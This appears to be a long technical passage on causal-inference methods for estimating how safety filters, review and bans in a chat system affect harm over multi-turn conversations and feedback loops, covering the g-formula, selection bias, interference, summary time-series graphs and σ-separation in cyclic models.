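Pearl and Robins (2013), in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, a paper that dates from 1995, give a graphical test for when the g-formula is valid. For interventions X1, …, Xn and an outcome Y, the analyst needs a set Zk of recorded variables for each turn k such that

1. no variable in Zk is a descendant of Xk, and
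2. the earlier interventions X1, …, Xk−1 and the sets Z1, …, Zk d-separate Xk from Y in the graph that remains after we delete all arrows out of Xk and all arrows into later interventions.

The ordinary backdoor test also deletes the arrows out of the intervention. The arrows into later interventions go because the policy will override however the system currently chooses them. If the condition holds in every turn, then

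P(y | do(x1, …, xn)) = Σ P(y | z1, …, zn, x1, …, xn) Π_k P(zk | z1, …, zk−1, x1, …, xk−1)

where the sum runs over all values of z1, …, zn. In the two-turn example the first set is empty, because nothing influences a coin toss, and the second contains the risk level Z2. Z2 is a descendant of X1 but not of X2, so the analyst may use it for the second turn only. If the system targets the first turn by risk too, the first set has to contain Z1, and the weights become P(z1) P(z2 | z1, x1).

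The condition can hold even when unrecorded factors influence the first intervention. In an example from Pearl and Robins, doctors give AIDS patients a drug that prevents a form of pneumonia. They choose the first dose using the patient's earlier history of pneumonia, which nobody recorded, and the second after seeing whether the patient has had a new episode. Because doctors can treat an episode, it does not itself affect survival, but it indicates the state of the immune system, which does affect survival. The two-turn g-formula is valid here, although P(z | x1) no longer describes the effect of the first dose on pneumonia. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe a study of formaldehyde exposure in which neither term of the formula has a causal interpretation, but the result is still correct.

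The company's equivalent is account history that affects the first intervention and the topic of the next request but has no other connection with harm. The condition fails if the history also predicts harm in some other way, or if the system uses any information about intent in the second turn without logging it.

Pearl and Robins give a graph in which a permissible adjustment set for the first turn leaves no valid choice for the second, though a valid sequence exists. They prove that the analyst can avoid this by picking a minimal set in each turn, one that stops being permissible if any variables are removed. Even then, the test is sufficient but not necessary, so another formula may recover an effect that fails it.

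### Estimation over many turns

The number of possible treatment histories doubles with each turn, and few conversations follow any one of them. If the pattern in the example continued for ten turns, about 270 of 100,000 conversations would have the intervention on throughout, and about 680 would have it off throughout. With so little data on each history, the analyst needs statistical models. The parametric g-formula fits one model for how each risk level follows from the history and another for the outcome, then uses them to predict the outcome under each policy. *gfoRmula* (Lin, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) implements this method as a software package.

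These models can show an effect where none exists. In the example where neither intervention affects harm, the first intervention doubles the share of high-risk requests and halves the harm rate among them, so the two changes cancel exactly. Standard regression models of the share and the rate usually cannot both be correct and still cancel exactly. With enough data, the analyst will then reject the true hypothesis of no effect, which Richardson and Rotnitzky call the "null paradox". A plain table of frequencies avoids the problem, but only when there are few turns and few risk levels.

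Weighting does not require a model of how risk evolves. Each conversation is weighted by the inverse of the probability of its treatments, given the risk levels before them. In the two-turn example, an always-on conversation gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 if its second request was high-risk and 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 if it was low-risk. This restores the 60:40 mix that an always-on policy would produce. A company that logs its system's treatment probabilities can use them directly. However, each turn multiplies the weight by another factor, so after ten turns a handful of conversations may dominate the estimate.

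### Review that depends on the second request

Now suppose reviewers choose second turns by risk alone, again reading 50% of high-risk ones and 1% of low-risk ones. The g-formula can then take its harm rates from reviewed conversations, as selection-backdoor adjustment does:

P(y2 | do(x1, x2)) = Σ_z2 P(y2 | x1, x2, z2, S=1) P(z2 | x1)

The weights still come from all traffic, and choosing the wrong ones changes the answer greatly.

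| Weights | Always on | Always off | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(z2 given x1) among reviewed conversations | 19.7% | 38.3% | −18.6 |
| P(z2) in all traffic | 9.6% | 19.1% | −9.6 |
| P(z2 given x1) in all traffic | 12.4% | 13.4% | −1.0 |

The selection-backdoor formula uses P(z2), which is correct when the intervention cannot change the risk level. Here, the formula corrects for review but ignores the feedback, and gives the per-turn estimate. Hafer and Marx's formula already allowed weights that depend on the treatment, and the g-formula with review applies the same idea across turns.

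The company therefore needs more unselected data than in the single-turn case. It has to record X1 for all traffic, or for a random sample, and link it to the risk of the same user's next request. A logging system that stores requests without a conversation identifier loses this link. The company still doesn't need X2 for unreviewed turns.

Even with the right formula, the estimate is imprecise. Out of 100,000 two-turn conversations, reviewers would read only about 40 that had a low-risk second request and the intervention in both turns. The standard error of the estimated effect would be about one percentage point, as large as the effect itself.

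### Earlier harm that triggers review

Reviewers often read a whole conversation because something went wrong early in it. Let Y1 be harm in the first turn. The graph then contains the path S ← Y1 ← U → Y2, so reviewed users are unusually likely to have harmful intent, and their second turns are unusually harmful.

Suppose 10% of users have harmful intent. In the first turn, 40% of them cause harm without the intervention and 20% with it, and no other users cause harm. In the second turn, 40% of them and 2% of other users cause harm, so the true second-turn harm rate is 5.8% whether or not the system intervened in the first turn. If reviewers read every conversation with first-turn harm and 1% of the rest, the second-turn harm rate among reviewed conversations is 28.5% after an intervention and 33.1% without one. These are five to six times the true rate, and the first intervention appears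 to lower second-turn harm by 4.6 percentage points. This difference arises because the intervention prevented some first-turn harm, so a larger share of the reviewed conversations with an intervention came from the 1% sample, which contains mostly ordinary users.

Adjusting for Z2 removes this bias only if the risk score captures everything about intent that matters. Pearl and Robins show that the analyst has to adjust for an earlier outcome when it also influences later treatment, and Y1 could enter the g-formula in the same way as Z2. But the weights would then include P(y1 | x1) in all traffic, and only reviewed conversations have harm labels. An analyst who knew the two review rates could count each conversation from the 1% sample a hundred times to recover the true 5.8%. This correction isn't available when harm reaches reviewers through complaints, because the review rates are then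 unknown.

### Bans that end the record

If the company bans a user after the first turn, there is no second turn to label. Robins treated the end of a record as one more intervention. The analyst can then use the g-formula or weighting to estimate what would have happened if no record had ended early, provided the recorded history explains who drops out. Richardson and Rotnitzky trace the idea to the observation that patients who stop attending a clinic differ from those who continue.

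For example, suppose an automatic flag marks 20% of users in the first turn, and the company bans half of the flagged users at random. Without bans, 30% of flagged users and 5% of others would cause harm in the second turn, or 10% overall. Among the users who remain, the rate is 7.8%. Counting each remaining flagged user twice gives the correct 10%.

Mohan and Pearl (2018) show in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* how to check from a graph whether such a correction is valid. They add a node for the cause of each missing value. They define data as missing at random if the fully recorded variables separate these nodes from all partly recorded or hidden variables. In their school example, the correction works if age determines which students conceal their weight, but fails if obese students conceal it because they are obese. It also fails when moderators ban users for intent they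 detected in the text but did not log.

Bans can also violate positivity. If the company bans every flagged user, no flagged users remain to represent those it banned. A company that only wants to measure harm on its own service can avoid the problem by counting banned users as zeros, just as it counts users who leave, which gives 7% in the example.

### Evidence that one reply changes later turns

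The 30% and 60% in the example are invented, and direct evidence on how interventions change later turns is scarce. The closest experiment is in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play users with psychiatric vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful). Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on.

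The researchers then found the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 and split the conversation into two copies at that point. One copy kept the reply, and the other replaced it with a safer rewrite. The simulated user and the chatbot then continued both conversations. The rewrite made the chatbot's next reply significantly less concerning. Over five later turns, the average difference was 0.41 points on the ten-point scale, and it did not shrink significantly. The methods section reports 518 branched conversations, while the caption to the results gives 482.

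Because both copies share the same history and the same simulated user, hidden intent cannot explain the difference. The experiment therefore supports an arrow from one turn's reply to later turns, but it does not show how much of the influence passes through the user. The chatbot's input includes its own earlier replies, so a safer reply could make later ones safer even if the user asked the same questions. In a separate test, the researchers softened the user's message instead, and the chatbot's reply became much less concerning. The two tests make it plausible that the feedback passes through both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

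The study measured how concerning the chatbot's replies were, not whether anyone came to harm. Its simulated users also had instructions to provoke failures. Clinicians rated the exchanges as broadly realistic (4.15 out of 5 on average), but realistic messages are weak evidence that real users would react to a rewrite as the simulated users did. A company could branch its own logged conversations like this, which is a form of deployment simulation, but it would have the same doubt about its simulated users.

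The safer reply in the study also reduced later risk, the opposite of its effect in the invented example. If an intervention lowered the share of high-risk second requests from 30% to 20%, the always-on policy would prevent 8.6 points of second-turn harm, but the per-turn estimate would be only 5.8 points. So a per-turn analysis can understate or overstate the benefit, depending on how users react.

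### Loops that connect different conversations

Everything so far assumes that the treatment of one conversation has no effect on harm in another. Statisticians call such an effect interference, and two common processes cause it.

Companies can use reviewed conversations to retrain the risk score, the filter or the model itself. This week's interventions affect which conversations reviewers read and what they find, and the resulting labels shape the system that handles all of next week's traffic. The unrolled graph then needs a node for the system's state in each week, with arrows into it from many conversations and out of it to many others.

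Randomizing the filter by conversation does not isolate this effect. If the company filters a random half of the conversations and retrains on reviewed cases from both halves, both halves use the same retrained system the following week, and any effect of retraining cancels out of the comparison. Filtering every conversation would also produce a different retrained system, since reviewers might find fewer examples of completed harm to use in training the next risk score.

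Users also learn from each other. Someone who meets a refusal may find a wording that gets past the filter and share it online. Suppose the filter lowers the harm rate from 5.8% to 2.9% when only half of users encounter it, but once everyone does, a workaround spreads and cancels half of the benefit. An experiment on half of the traffic would correctly estimate a 2.9-point reduction at that level of use, but the full launch would reduce the rate by only 1.45 points. Workarounds could also spread within the experiment and make treated conversations more harmful than they would have been in a smaller trial.

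Under interference, P(Y | do(X=1)) for a single conversation does not fully define the target, because the outcome also depends on what the system does in all the other conversations. The analyst has to compare whole periods or separate groups of users, so that each contains the full feedback loop. A company with millions of conversations may have only a few dozen such units, and the uncertainty in its estimate should reflect the number of units.

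### Graphs that drop the time order

A company may keep only daily totals of filter use, risky requests and harm, without the order of events. Its staff may know that these influence one another but not how quickly. They can draw a summary causal graph, which has one node for each series of measurements. An arrow from one series to another means that values of the first influence values of the second at the same time or later. Feedback appears as a cycle in this graph, even though the unrolled graph has no cycles.

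One summary graph can correspond to many unrolled graphs, and an effect is identifiable from the summary graph only if a single formula is correct for all of them. *Identifiability of total effects from abstractions of time series causal graphs* (Assaad, Devijver and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that fits the company's problem. Suppose the company wants the effect of yesterday's filter setting on today's harm. If staff chose the setting after seeing yesterday's risk, the risk is a confounder and the analyst has to adjust for it. If the setting changed what users asked yesterday, part of its effect passes through the risk and the analyst must not adjust for it. The summary graph has arrows both ways between the setting and the risk, so it allows both cases, and no adjustment set works for both.

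This is the dilemma of Z2 again, but the g-formula cannot resolve it unless we know which came first. Assaad and colleagues prove that a little timing information is enough. An extended summary graph shows which influences act within a period and which act from earlier periods. The total effect is always identifiable from such a graph if there is no hidden confounding, the causal relationships stay constant over time, and influences within a period form no cycle. A company with daily totals therefore needs to know only whether, within a day, the filter responds to risk or risk responds to the filter. If both happen, it needs totals over shorter periods.

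The problem is even easier when every effect takes at least one period, because an ordinary summary graph then contains the necessary timing information. *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (2012) gives a backdoor criterion for graphs in which each node is a whole series, and includes an example where the effect cannot be identified if one series is unobserved.

For summary graphs that allow both cycles and effects within a period, Assaad and colleagues give a test for the effect of X on Y a given number of periods later. If no directed path leads from X to Y, the effect is zero. Otherwise adjustment works unless one of these holds:

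- the lag is at least one period, and X lies on a cycle with some other variable that does not pass through Y;
- an open backdoor path from X to Y passes through other variables, all of which X influences;
- Y influences X directly, and either the lag is not exactly one period or Y lies on a further cycle, which includes influencing its own later values.

A loop between the filter and risk fails this test at every lag. With a lag of a day or more, the filter and risk form a cycle that does not pass through harm. Within the same day, the path from the filter back through risk to harm is an open backdoor path, and the filter itself influences risk. The effect is identifiable from turn-by-turn logs of the same loop, so the failure comes entirely from discarding the order of the turns.

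Some feedback loops pass the test. Assaad and colleagues apply it to high blood pressure and declining kidney function, each of which can worsen the other. In their graph, neither series influences its own later values, and the effect in each direction is identifiable at a lag of one period. Their second example is transaction fees and the number of active wallets on the Ethereum network. Because fees influence their own later values, the effect of wallets on fees is not identifiable at a lag of one, but the effect of fees on wallets is. If a company tightens its filter after days with much harm, and harm tends to persist from one day to the next, the effect of the filter on harm is not identifiable, like the effect of wallets on fees.

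*On Efficient Adjustment for Micro Causal Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (Belciug, Ferreira and Assaad, 2025) reports that these conditions are now known to be complete for adjustment, so when they fail, no adjustment set works. It also gives a simpler version of the test and a criterion that finds many valid adjustment sets, where the earlier work supplied only two. Valid sets can differ widely in how precise an estimate they give, so it matters which one is used.

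Direct effects can be easier to identify than total effects. *Identifiability of Direct Effects from Summary Causal Graphs* (Ferreira and Assaad, 2024) gives complete conditions for identifying them in linear models without hidden confounding. When the filter and risk influence each other but harm influences neither, the filter's direct effect on harm meets these conditions, even though its total effect does not. But the direct effect leaves out effects through users' later requests, which are the feedback the company wanted to include.

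Most of these results assume no hidden confounding, and hidden intent violates that assumption. *Towards identifiability of micro total effects in summary causal graphs* (Assaad, 2024) gives conditions that allow hidden confounding if a recorded variable intercepts every directed path from the intervention to the outcome. A filter that works only by changing the recorded reply might qualify, but its effect at a later period fails the conditions if the filter lies on a cycle. Hidden variables also complicate the unrolled graph when a process has no clear beginning. *Causal Identification in Time Series Models* (2025) points out that a naive use of the standard identification algorithm would have to cover the entire past. That past may go back years for a feedback loop through retraining, though a conversation starts with its first message.

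The assumption that causal relationships stay constant is just as doubtful for daily totals. Retraining changes how the filter responds to risk, and users who learn workarounds change how the filter affects harm, so an average over many months may mix several effects. Assaad and colleagues also stress that the cycles in a summary graph come only from merging time points, unlike those in equilibrium models, where variables determine one another simultaneously.

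## Feedback represented as a cycle

Suppose the company keeps one row per week instead of daily totals, with the harm rate, the intervention rate and a summary of typical requests. Users react to a refusal within seconds, so many rounds of feedback between interventions and requests finish within a single week, and the row shows only the end result. No choice of lag can recover the order of those rounds, so the analyst has to draw one arrow from the intervention rate to the requests and another from the requests to the intervention rate.

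*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) explains that such cycles can appear when we approximate a process over time or describe its equilibrium, the state in which its variables no longer change one another. Prices and quantities in a market are the classic example. Background variables measured at a single time may also have affected one another in a cycle. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (Garcez Vicente, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar, 2026) gives the example of cancer patients whose lifestyle affects their health, which affects their employment, which in turn affects their lifestyle, all before treatment starts.

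### Equations that hold at the same time

A cyclic structural causal model has the same components as an acyclic one, including the unobserved factors, or noise. In an acyclic model, we can compute the variables one after another, starting with those that have no causes. A loop has no such starting point, so we treat the functions as simultaneous equations. A solution is a set of values that satisfies all of them.

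The two-turn example provides a pair of equations. There, 30% of users made a high-risk second request if the system had not intervened and 60% did if it had, while the system intervened on 80% of high-risk requests and 20% of low-risk ones. Suppose long conversations continue in this way. If A is the share of requests that get the intervention and R is the share that are high-risk, then

- A = 0.2 + 0.6R
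- R = 0.3 + 0.3A

The only solution is R = 0.439 and A = 0.463. When 43.9% of requests are high-risk, the system intervenes on 46.3% of all requests, and users respond by making 43.9% of their next requests high-risk. Conversations approach these values quickly. If 10% of first requests are high-risk, the share is 37.8% at the second request, 42.8% at the third and 43.7% at the fourth.

Applying do(A=1) removes the equation for A, which cuts the loop and gives R = 0.6, while do(A=0) gives R = 0.3. The always-on and always-off policies produced these same shares when we followed the feedback turn by turn.

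In weekly data, A and R would vary around their equilibrium as unobserved disturbances push each up or down. An analyst might regress R on A to estimate how much the intervention raises risk. If the disturbances to A and R are independent and equally large, the slope is 0.66, more than twice the true 0.3, because it also reflects the system's response to risk. Ni (2026) points out in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that feedback at equilibrium can produce an association, just as a direct effect or a hidden common cause can.

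Feedback can reverse the sign of the estimate. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, describe a stable loop of two variables in which holding one variable one unit higher raises the other by one unit. Regression on data from the running loop estimates this effect as −0.125.

### Why the solution has to exist and be unique

Simultaneous equations can have many solutions or none. In an example from Bongers and colleagues, the equations are x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁. Any pair of equal numbers is a solution, so the model does not determine a distribution. If we change the first equation to x₁ = x₂ + 1, no solution exists.

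Both problems could arise in a deployment. Suppose staff make the filter strict when most requests are risky and lenient otherwise, and users react to a strict filter by sending mostly risky requests and to a lenient one by sending mostly safe requests. A strict filter with risky requests fits both rules, and so does a lenient filter with safe requests, so the model gives no single harm rate. If users instead react to a strict filter by sending mostly safe requests and to a lenient one by sending mostly risky requests, no combination fits both rules.

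A model with a unique solution may lose it under an intervention. Suppose the filter's strictness F rises one for one with the number of workaround attempts J, and J rises one for one with F. An appeals team makes a correction W, which loosens the filter when it is strict:

- F = J + W
- J = F
- W = −F + e

Here e is noise, and the only solution is F = J = e with W = 0. If the company fixes the correction at W = 1, the remaining equations are F = J + 1 and J = F, which contradict each other. The model therefore does not determine what would happen under that policy.

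Bongers and colleagues avoid such cases by working with simple models. A model is simple if every subset of its equations has a unique solution for its own variables, given the values of all the others. Every acyclic model is simple, but the appeals example isn't, because the equations for F and J have no unique solution when we hold W fixed. Intervening on any variable in a simple model, or leaving out unrecorded variables, gives another simple model with well-defined distributions.

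*Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (Forré and Mooij, 2019) uses a broader class of models called input/output structural causal models. Some nodes are inputs, such as a filter setting, which somebody chooses from outside and which need no probability distribution. Each loop has its own function, which computes all the variables in the loop from whatever enters it. These functions must be compatible, meaning that the values computed for a large loop also satisfy the function of every smaller loop inside it.

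Mechanisms are guaranteed to be compatible only when the model has no cycles. Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles*, compare the mechanisms to gears. Gears in a row can always turn together, but a ring with an odd number of gears locks, even though each gear meshes properly with its neighbours.

They also prove that all the solutions exist, are unique and are compatible if applying each loop's equations once always brings any two starting points closer together by at least some fixed proportion. Applying the equations repeatedly then leads to the solutions from any starting point. The equations for A and R meet this condition because each full round of feedback shrinks a difference in R to 18% of its size.

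### Where d-separation fails

Even when every solution exists and is unique, d-separation can give wrong answers. Suppose a company runs several versions of its model and assigns them to users at random. The version influences the outputs, outputs and prompts influence each other, and the user's intent influences the prompts:

version → outputs ⇄ prompts ← intent

Version and intent are independent across all conversations. By d-separation, they are also independent among conversations with the same outputs and prompts. Conditioning on outputs blocks one path between them, version → outputs → prompts ← intent, because outputs are the middle of a chain. Conditioning on prompts blocks the other path, version → outputs ← prompts ← intent, for the same reason.

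Spirtes (2013), in *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models*, a paper that dates from 1995, shows with this same graph that the conclusion can be false. Let W be how extreme the outputs are and Q how extreme the prompts are, both measured from their averages. The equations are

- W = V × Q + noise
- Q = U × W + noise

V, which depends on the version, sets how strongly prompts affect outputs. U, the user's intent, sets how strongly outputs affect prompts. Spirtes gives V, U and both noise terms normal distributions, but the failure is easier to see if V and U are each either 0 or 0.9, with equal probability.

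When V and U are both 0.9, outputs and prompts reinforce each other, and most conversations end up far from the average. A conversation with average outputs and prompts (W = Q = 0) is therefore evidence that V and U are not both 0.9. The probability density at that point is proportional to |1 − VU|, which equals 0.19 if both are 0.9 and 1 otherwise. Among these conversations, half of the users have U = 0.9 if V = 0, but only 16% (0.19/1.19) do if V = 0.9.

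This dependence could mislead a company that wants to know whether the version affects harm in a way the text doesn't show. Suppose harm depends only on intent, and 40% of users with U = 0.9 cause harm, compared with 2% of the others. Among the average conversations, the harm rate is 21% with V = 0 and 8% with V = 0.9. An analyst who relied on d-separation would wrongly conclude that the version with V = 0.9 greatly reduces harm.

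The joint density contains the factor |1 − VU| for all values of W and Q, and this factor cannot be split into one part for the version and another for intent. (Spirtes's paper prints the reciprocal of this factor, but the dependence holds either way.) If the equations were linear, with fixed coefficients a and b in place of V and U, the factor would be the constant |1 − ab| and would not link version and intent. Spirtes proves that d-separation is valid for every linear model with independent noise, with or without cycles.

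D-separation can also fail without multiplication. Forré and Mooij describe a ring of four variables, where each equals an S-shaped function of the one before it, plus noise. D-separation implies that two opposite variables are independent given the other two, but they are not.

Discrete variables help, but not in every case. In *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, Pearl (2013; written with Dechter in 1996) argued that d-separation is valid for feedback systems with discrete variables. In *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, Neal (2011; first published in 2000) found a counterexample with seven yes/no variables. One loop has two solutions, and a second loop further downstream has a solution only if the first takes a particular one of them. The whole system therefore has exactly one solution, but only because the downstream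 loop determines a value upstream, against the direction of the arrows.

Pearl suggested to Neal a repair that requires the system to be able to reach its solution by repeatedly updating each variable from its causes. The counterexample fails this requirement because two of its variables can flip back and forth forever. Bongers and colleagues show that d-separation is valid for simple models with discrete variables, but the counterexample isn't a simple model because its upstream loop has two solutions. A company can't rely on this result just by rounding its scores to "high" and "low" because, as Neal warns, equations with rounded variables may have several solutions or none.

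### The σ-separation rule

σ-separation is a stricter rule that remains valid for nonlinear loops. It uses loop components, which are sets of variables that all influence one another through directed paths. A variable outside every loop is a component by itself. Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, explain that the rule differs from d-separation in a single condition. A set of variables C blocks a path if the path contains

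- a collider that is not in C and has no descendants in C, or
- a chain or fork variable that is in C and has an arrow along the path into a different loop component.

Only the condition about a different component is new. Forré and Mooij's intuition is that variables inside a loop depend on each other so strongly that conditioning can block a path only where the path leaves the loop.

In the example, outputs and prompts form one loop component, and version and intent each form their own. We check both paths between version and intent to test whether they are σ-separated given outputs and prompts.

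1. On version → outputs → prompts ← intent, outputs are the middle of a chain and we condition on them. But their arrow along the path leads to prompts, in the same component, so they don't block the path. Prompts are a collider that we condition on, so they don't block it either. The path is open.
2. On version → outputs ← prompts ← intent, outputs are a collider that we condition on. Prompts are the middle of a chain, and their arrow leads to outputs, in the same component. This path is open too.

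The graph therefore does not imply independence, which agrees with the calculation. If we condition on nothing, every path between version and intent contains a collider, so the two are σ-separated, as they should be when the company assigns versions at random.

The rule still yields useful independences where a path leaves a loop. Suppose harm depends only on the outputs and never influences later prompts. The path version → outputs → harm then leaves the loop at outputs, so conditioning on outputs blocks it, and harm is independent of the version given the outputs. This independence would no longer hold if intent also affected harm directly and the analyst conditioned on prompts as well, because the path version → outputs → prompts ← intent → harm would be open.

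Forré and Mooij prove that every independence implied by σ-separation holds in their input/output models, and the same is true of simple models. d-separation implies all of these independences and sometimes more, so an analyst who uses σ-separation for a linear loop will miss some real independences. In their 2018 paper, Forré and Mooij conjecture that typical nonlinear models have no independences beyond those σ-separation implies. σ-separation is the safer choice for a company that doesn't know the functional form of its users' reactions.

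### Acyclification

An analyst can get the same answers by converting the graph into one without cycles and applying ordinary d-separation. Spirtes introduced an early version of this conversion, the "collapsed graph", and Mooij and Claassen use a general form called acyclification. For a graph with only single-headed arrows, the steps are as follows.

1. Delete the arrows inside each loop component.
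2. Put the component's variables in any order and draw an arrow from each to every later one.
3. If an outside variable has an arrow into any member of the component, draw an arrow from it to every member.
4. Leave all other arrows as they are.

In the example, we can replace the two-way influence with outputs → prompts. We must then also add arrows from version to prompts and from intent to outputs. Conditioning on outputs opens the new path version → outputs ← intent, so d-separation now gives the right answer. Using prompts → outputs instead would give the same answer, because two variables are σ-separated in the original graph exactly when they are d-separated in any of its acyclifications.

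The added arrows have no causal meaning, so an analyst must not use them to work out the effect of an intervention. If the company fixed the outputs, say by giving every user a scripted reply, the version could no longer influence the prompts. Deleting the arrows into outputs in the original graph correctly disconnects the version from everything else, but doing so in the converted graph would wrongly leave the added arrow from version to prompts. The analyst therefore has to modify the original graph before converting it.

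Acyclification is mainly useful for extending results about graphs without cycles to graphs with them. Garcez Vicente and colleagues use it to extend a method for choosing adjustment variables. Mooij and Claassen use it to study Fast Causal Inference, an algorithm that learns causal graphs from patterns of independence and was designed for data without feedback. They prove that the algorithm also gives correct output for simple cyclic models. Their proof assumes no selection bias, so a company can't rely on it when learning a graph from reviewed conversations alone, but Mooij and Claassen expect the result to extend to that case.

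### Whether the loop settles

A feedback loop's equations can have a unique solution even if the loop never settles there. Desai and colleagues illustrate this with two variables that push each other in opposite directions, like a swing's position and speed, with some damping that slows both. After a constant push begins, a system with a damping of 0.3 settles, with one variable at 0.478. Without damping, that variable swings between 0 and 1 forever. The equations still have a unique solution, at 0.5, and the variable's average over time approaches it. An analyst who found that long-run averages matched the equilibrium model might wrongly conclude that the system had settled.

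Loops that adjust in steps can also fail by overcorrecting, as a digital thermostat might at every reading. In an example from Desai and colleagues, each new value is (0.5 − K) times the previous one plus noise, where K is the strength of the correction. The equilibrium is the same for every positive K, but the variance around it grows from 1.33 to 50.3 as K rises from 1 to 1.49. At 1.5, the swings from one side to the other no longer die down. The equilibrium equations don't show this instability, but the growing swings would be visible in the data.

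A nonlinear loop can also settle even though its equations lack a unique solution. For example, it may have two settled states, each of which attracts the system when it is nearby.

### Users and filters that keep adapting

Desai and colleagues study engineered systems such as power converters and lines of automated vehicles. Their results apply to linear systems or to small disturbances around a steady state. They do not discuss AI deployments, so applying their distinction to users and filters goes beyond their paper. The figures that follow are invented.

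Suppose 10% of requests are risky when the filter is at its normal setting. Each extra step of strictness discourages some users and lowers that share by one percentage point in the same week. Every Monday, staff set the filter k steps above normal for each point by which last week's share exceeded 10%, or k steps below normal for each point by which it fell short. Then a news story raises the share to 14% for one week.

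| Response per point (k) | Share of risky requests, week by week |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14%, 8%, 11%, 9.5%, … |
| 1 | 14%, 6%, 14%, 6%, … |
| 1.2 | 14%, 5.2%, 15.8%, 3.1%, … |

For every k, the equilibrium equations have the same unique solution, a share of 10% with the filter at its normal setting. The system returns to this equilibrium only if k is below 1. At k = 1, the share averages 10% but is not close to 10% in any week. At higher values of k, the swings grow until the filter reaches its limit.

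The swings matter even if the company only cares about averages. Suppose 30% of risky requests lead to harm at the normal setting, and each step of strictness lowers that share by two percentage points. At equilibrium, the harm rate is 3.0% of all requests. With k = 1, the rate alternates between 1.3% in strict weeks and 5.3% in lenient ones, which averages 3.3%. An equilibrium model would correctly predict the average strictness and the average share of risky requests, but it would understate harm by about a tenth because the filter is always most lenient when risky requests are most common.

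Holding the filter at one setting would end these swings. If staff kept it four steps above normal, the share of risky requests would stay at 6% and the harm rate at 1.3%, whatever k had been. A policy such as do(X=1) can therefore have a well-defined long-run effect even though the system that produced the logs never settled. The company still has to ask whether the remaining loops, such as those between prompts and outputs or between users who copy each other, would settle.

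When users share workarounds, the feedback cycle could easily have two stable equilibria. Users test, repair and pass on a workaround that many of them know, while one that few know may disappear after the next update. The harm rate under an always-on filter would then depend on whether a workaround had already spread when the company introduced the filter, and a model with a single equilibrium could not represent both outcomes.

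The speed of the feedback also matters, because an analyst can treat weekly figures as settled only if the feedback finishes well before anything else changes. How much faster it must be depends on the purpose. For a line of vehicles, Desai and colleagues report that a fivefold difference in speed was enough to predict a slower controller's rate of response to within 1%, but predicting the variance of its fluctuations to within 10% took about a 76-fold difference. Users can rephrase a refused request within a minute, so that loop may well be close to settled in weekly data. Learning to evade a new filter might take them months, so that loop would never settle if the company updated the filter every few weeks.

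The feedback loop may also have no equilibrium. When users invent new kinds of attack and staff respond with new kinds of defence, the functions in the model change along with the values of its variables. I think this is the most likely situation for filters that face determined attackers, and an equilibrium model would misdescribe it. The unrolled graph can still represent it, because the functions can differ in each period.

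## Adjustment formulas in models with cycles

Forré and Mooij used σ-separation to extend adjustment to graphs with cycles. Their 2019 theorem covers confounding, selective review and feedback together, but whether its conditions hold depends on where the cycle is in the graph.

### The general adjustment theorem

The backdoor criterion refers to paths with an arrow into X, which is awkward in a loop because a path that leaves X can come back to it. Forré and Mooij instead add an intervention node, I_X, with a single arrow I_X → X. When I_X is "off", the system determines X as usual. Any other value of I_X fixes X at that value. A variable that is independent of I_X has the same distribution whether or not somebody sets X.

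The theorem splits the adjustment set Z into a core, Z⁺, and extra variables, Z⁻, much as the selection-backdoor criterion does. It also allows a set L that the formula leaves out. The conditions, all checked by σ-separation, are

1. (Z⁺, L) ⊥⊥ I_X
2. Y ⊥⊥ (I_X, Z⁻) | X, Z⁺, L
3. Y ⊥⊥ S | X, Z
4. L ⊥⊥ X | Z

If they hold, reviewed harm rates and unselected data on Z give the effect:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(z)

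Condition 1 means that setting the intervention doesn't change Z⁺ or L. Condition 2 means that, among cases with the same X, Z⁺ and L, harm is equally common whether somebody set X or the system chose it, and Z⁻ carries no further information about harm. Condition 3 is the usual requirement that review is unrelated to harm once we know X and Z. Condition 4 means that L carries no information about which cases were treated once we know Z.

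The proof takes four steps.

1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z⁺,l P(y | x, z⁺, l) P(z⁺, l). Condition 1 removes do(x) from the weights, and condition 2 removes it from the harm rates.
2. = Σ_z,l P(y | x, z, l) P(z, l). By condition 2, adding Z⁻ changes nothing.
3. = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z). Condition 4 lets us replace P(l | z) with P(l | x, z), and L then sums out.
4. = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(z), by condition 3.

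L no longer appears in the formula, so the company doesn't need to record it. Earlier work showed that the criterion covers every valid adjustment set when L can include hidden variables, the graph has no cycles and every case is labelled. Forré and Mooij don't claim this for graphs with cycles, so a failed condition doesn't by itself prove the formula wrong.

If L is empty, the conditions reduce to a selection-backdoor criterion for graphs with cycles. If Z⁻ is also empty and every conversation has a label, the two remaining requirements, Z ⊥⊥ I_X and Y ⊥⊥ I_X | X, Z, are the backdoor criterion. In a graph without cycles, σ-separation and d-separation agree, so both criteria reduce to their original versions.

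The full theorem also covers the effect within a subgroup, such as one country, or with another setting held fixed, such as a rate limit. Forré and Mooij extend two other adjustment formulas to cycles, one for a company with no unselected data and one for a company with unselected data on only part of Z. The second formula has nine conditions.

The table lists five places where a loop could occur. Z is the risk level before the intervention and R is the riskiness of later requests. "Fails" means that no choice of Z and L meets the conditions.

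| Loop | What determines review | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Among covariates that precede the intervention | The covariates | Can work |
| Harm ⇄ later requests | Z | Can work |
| Harm ⇄ later requests | R | Fails |
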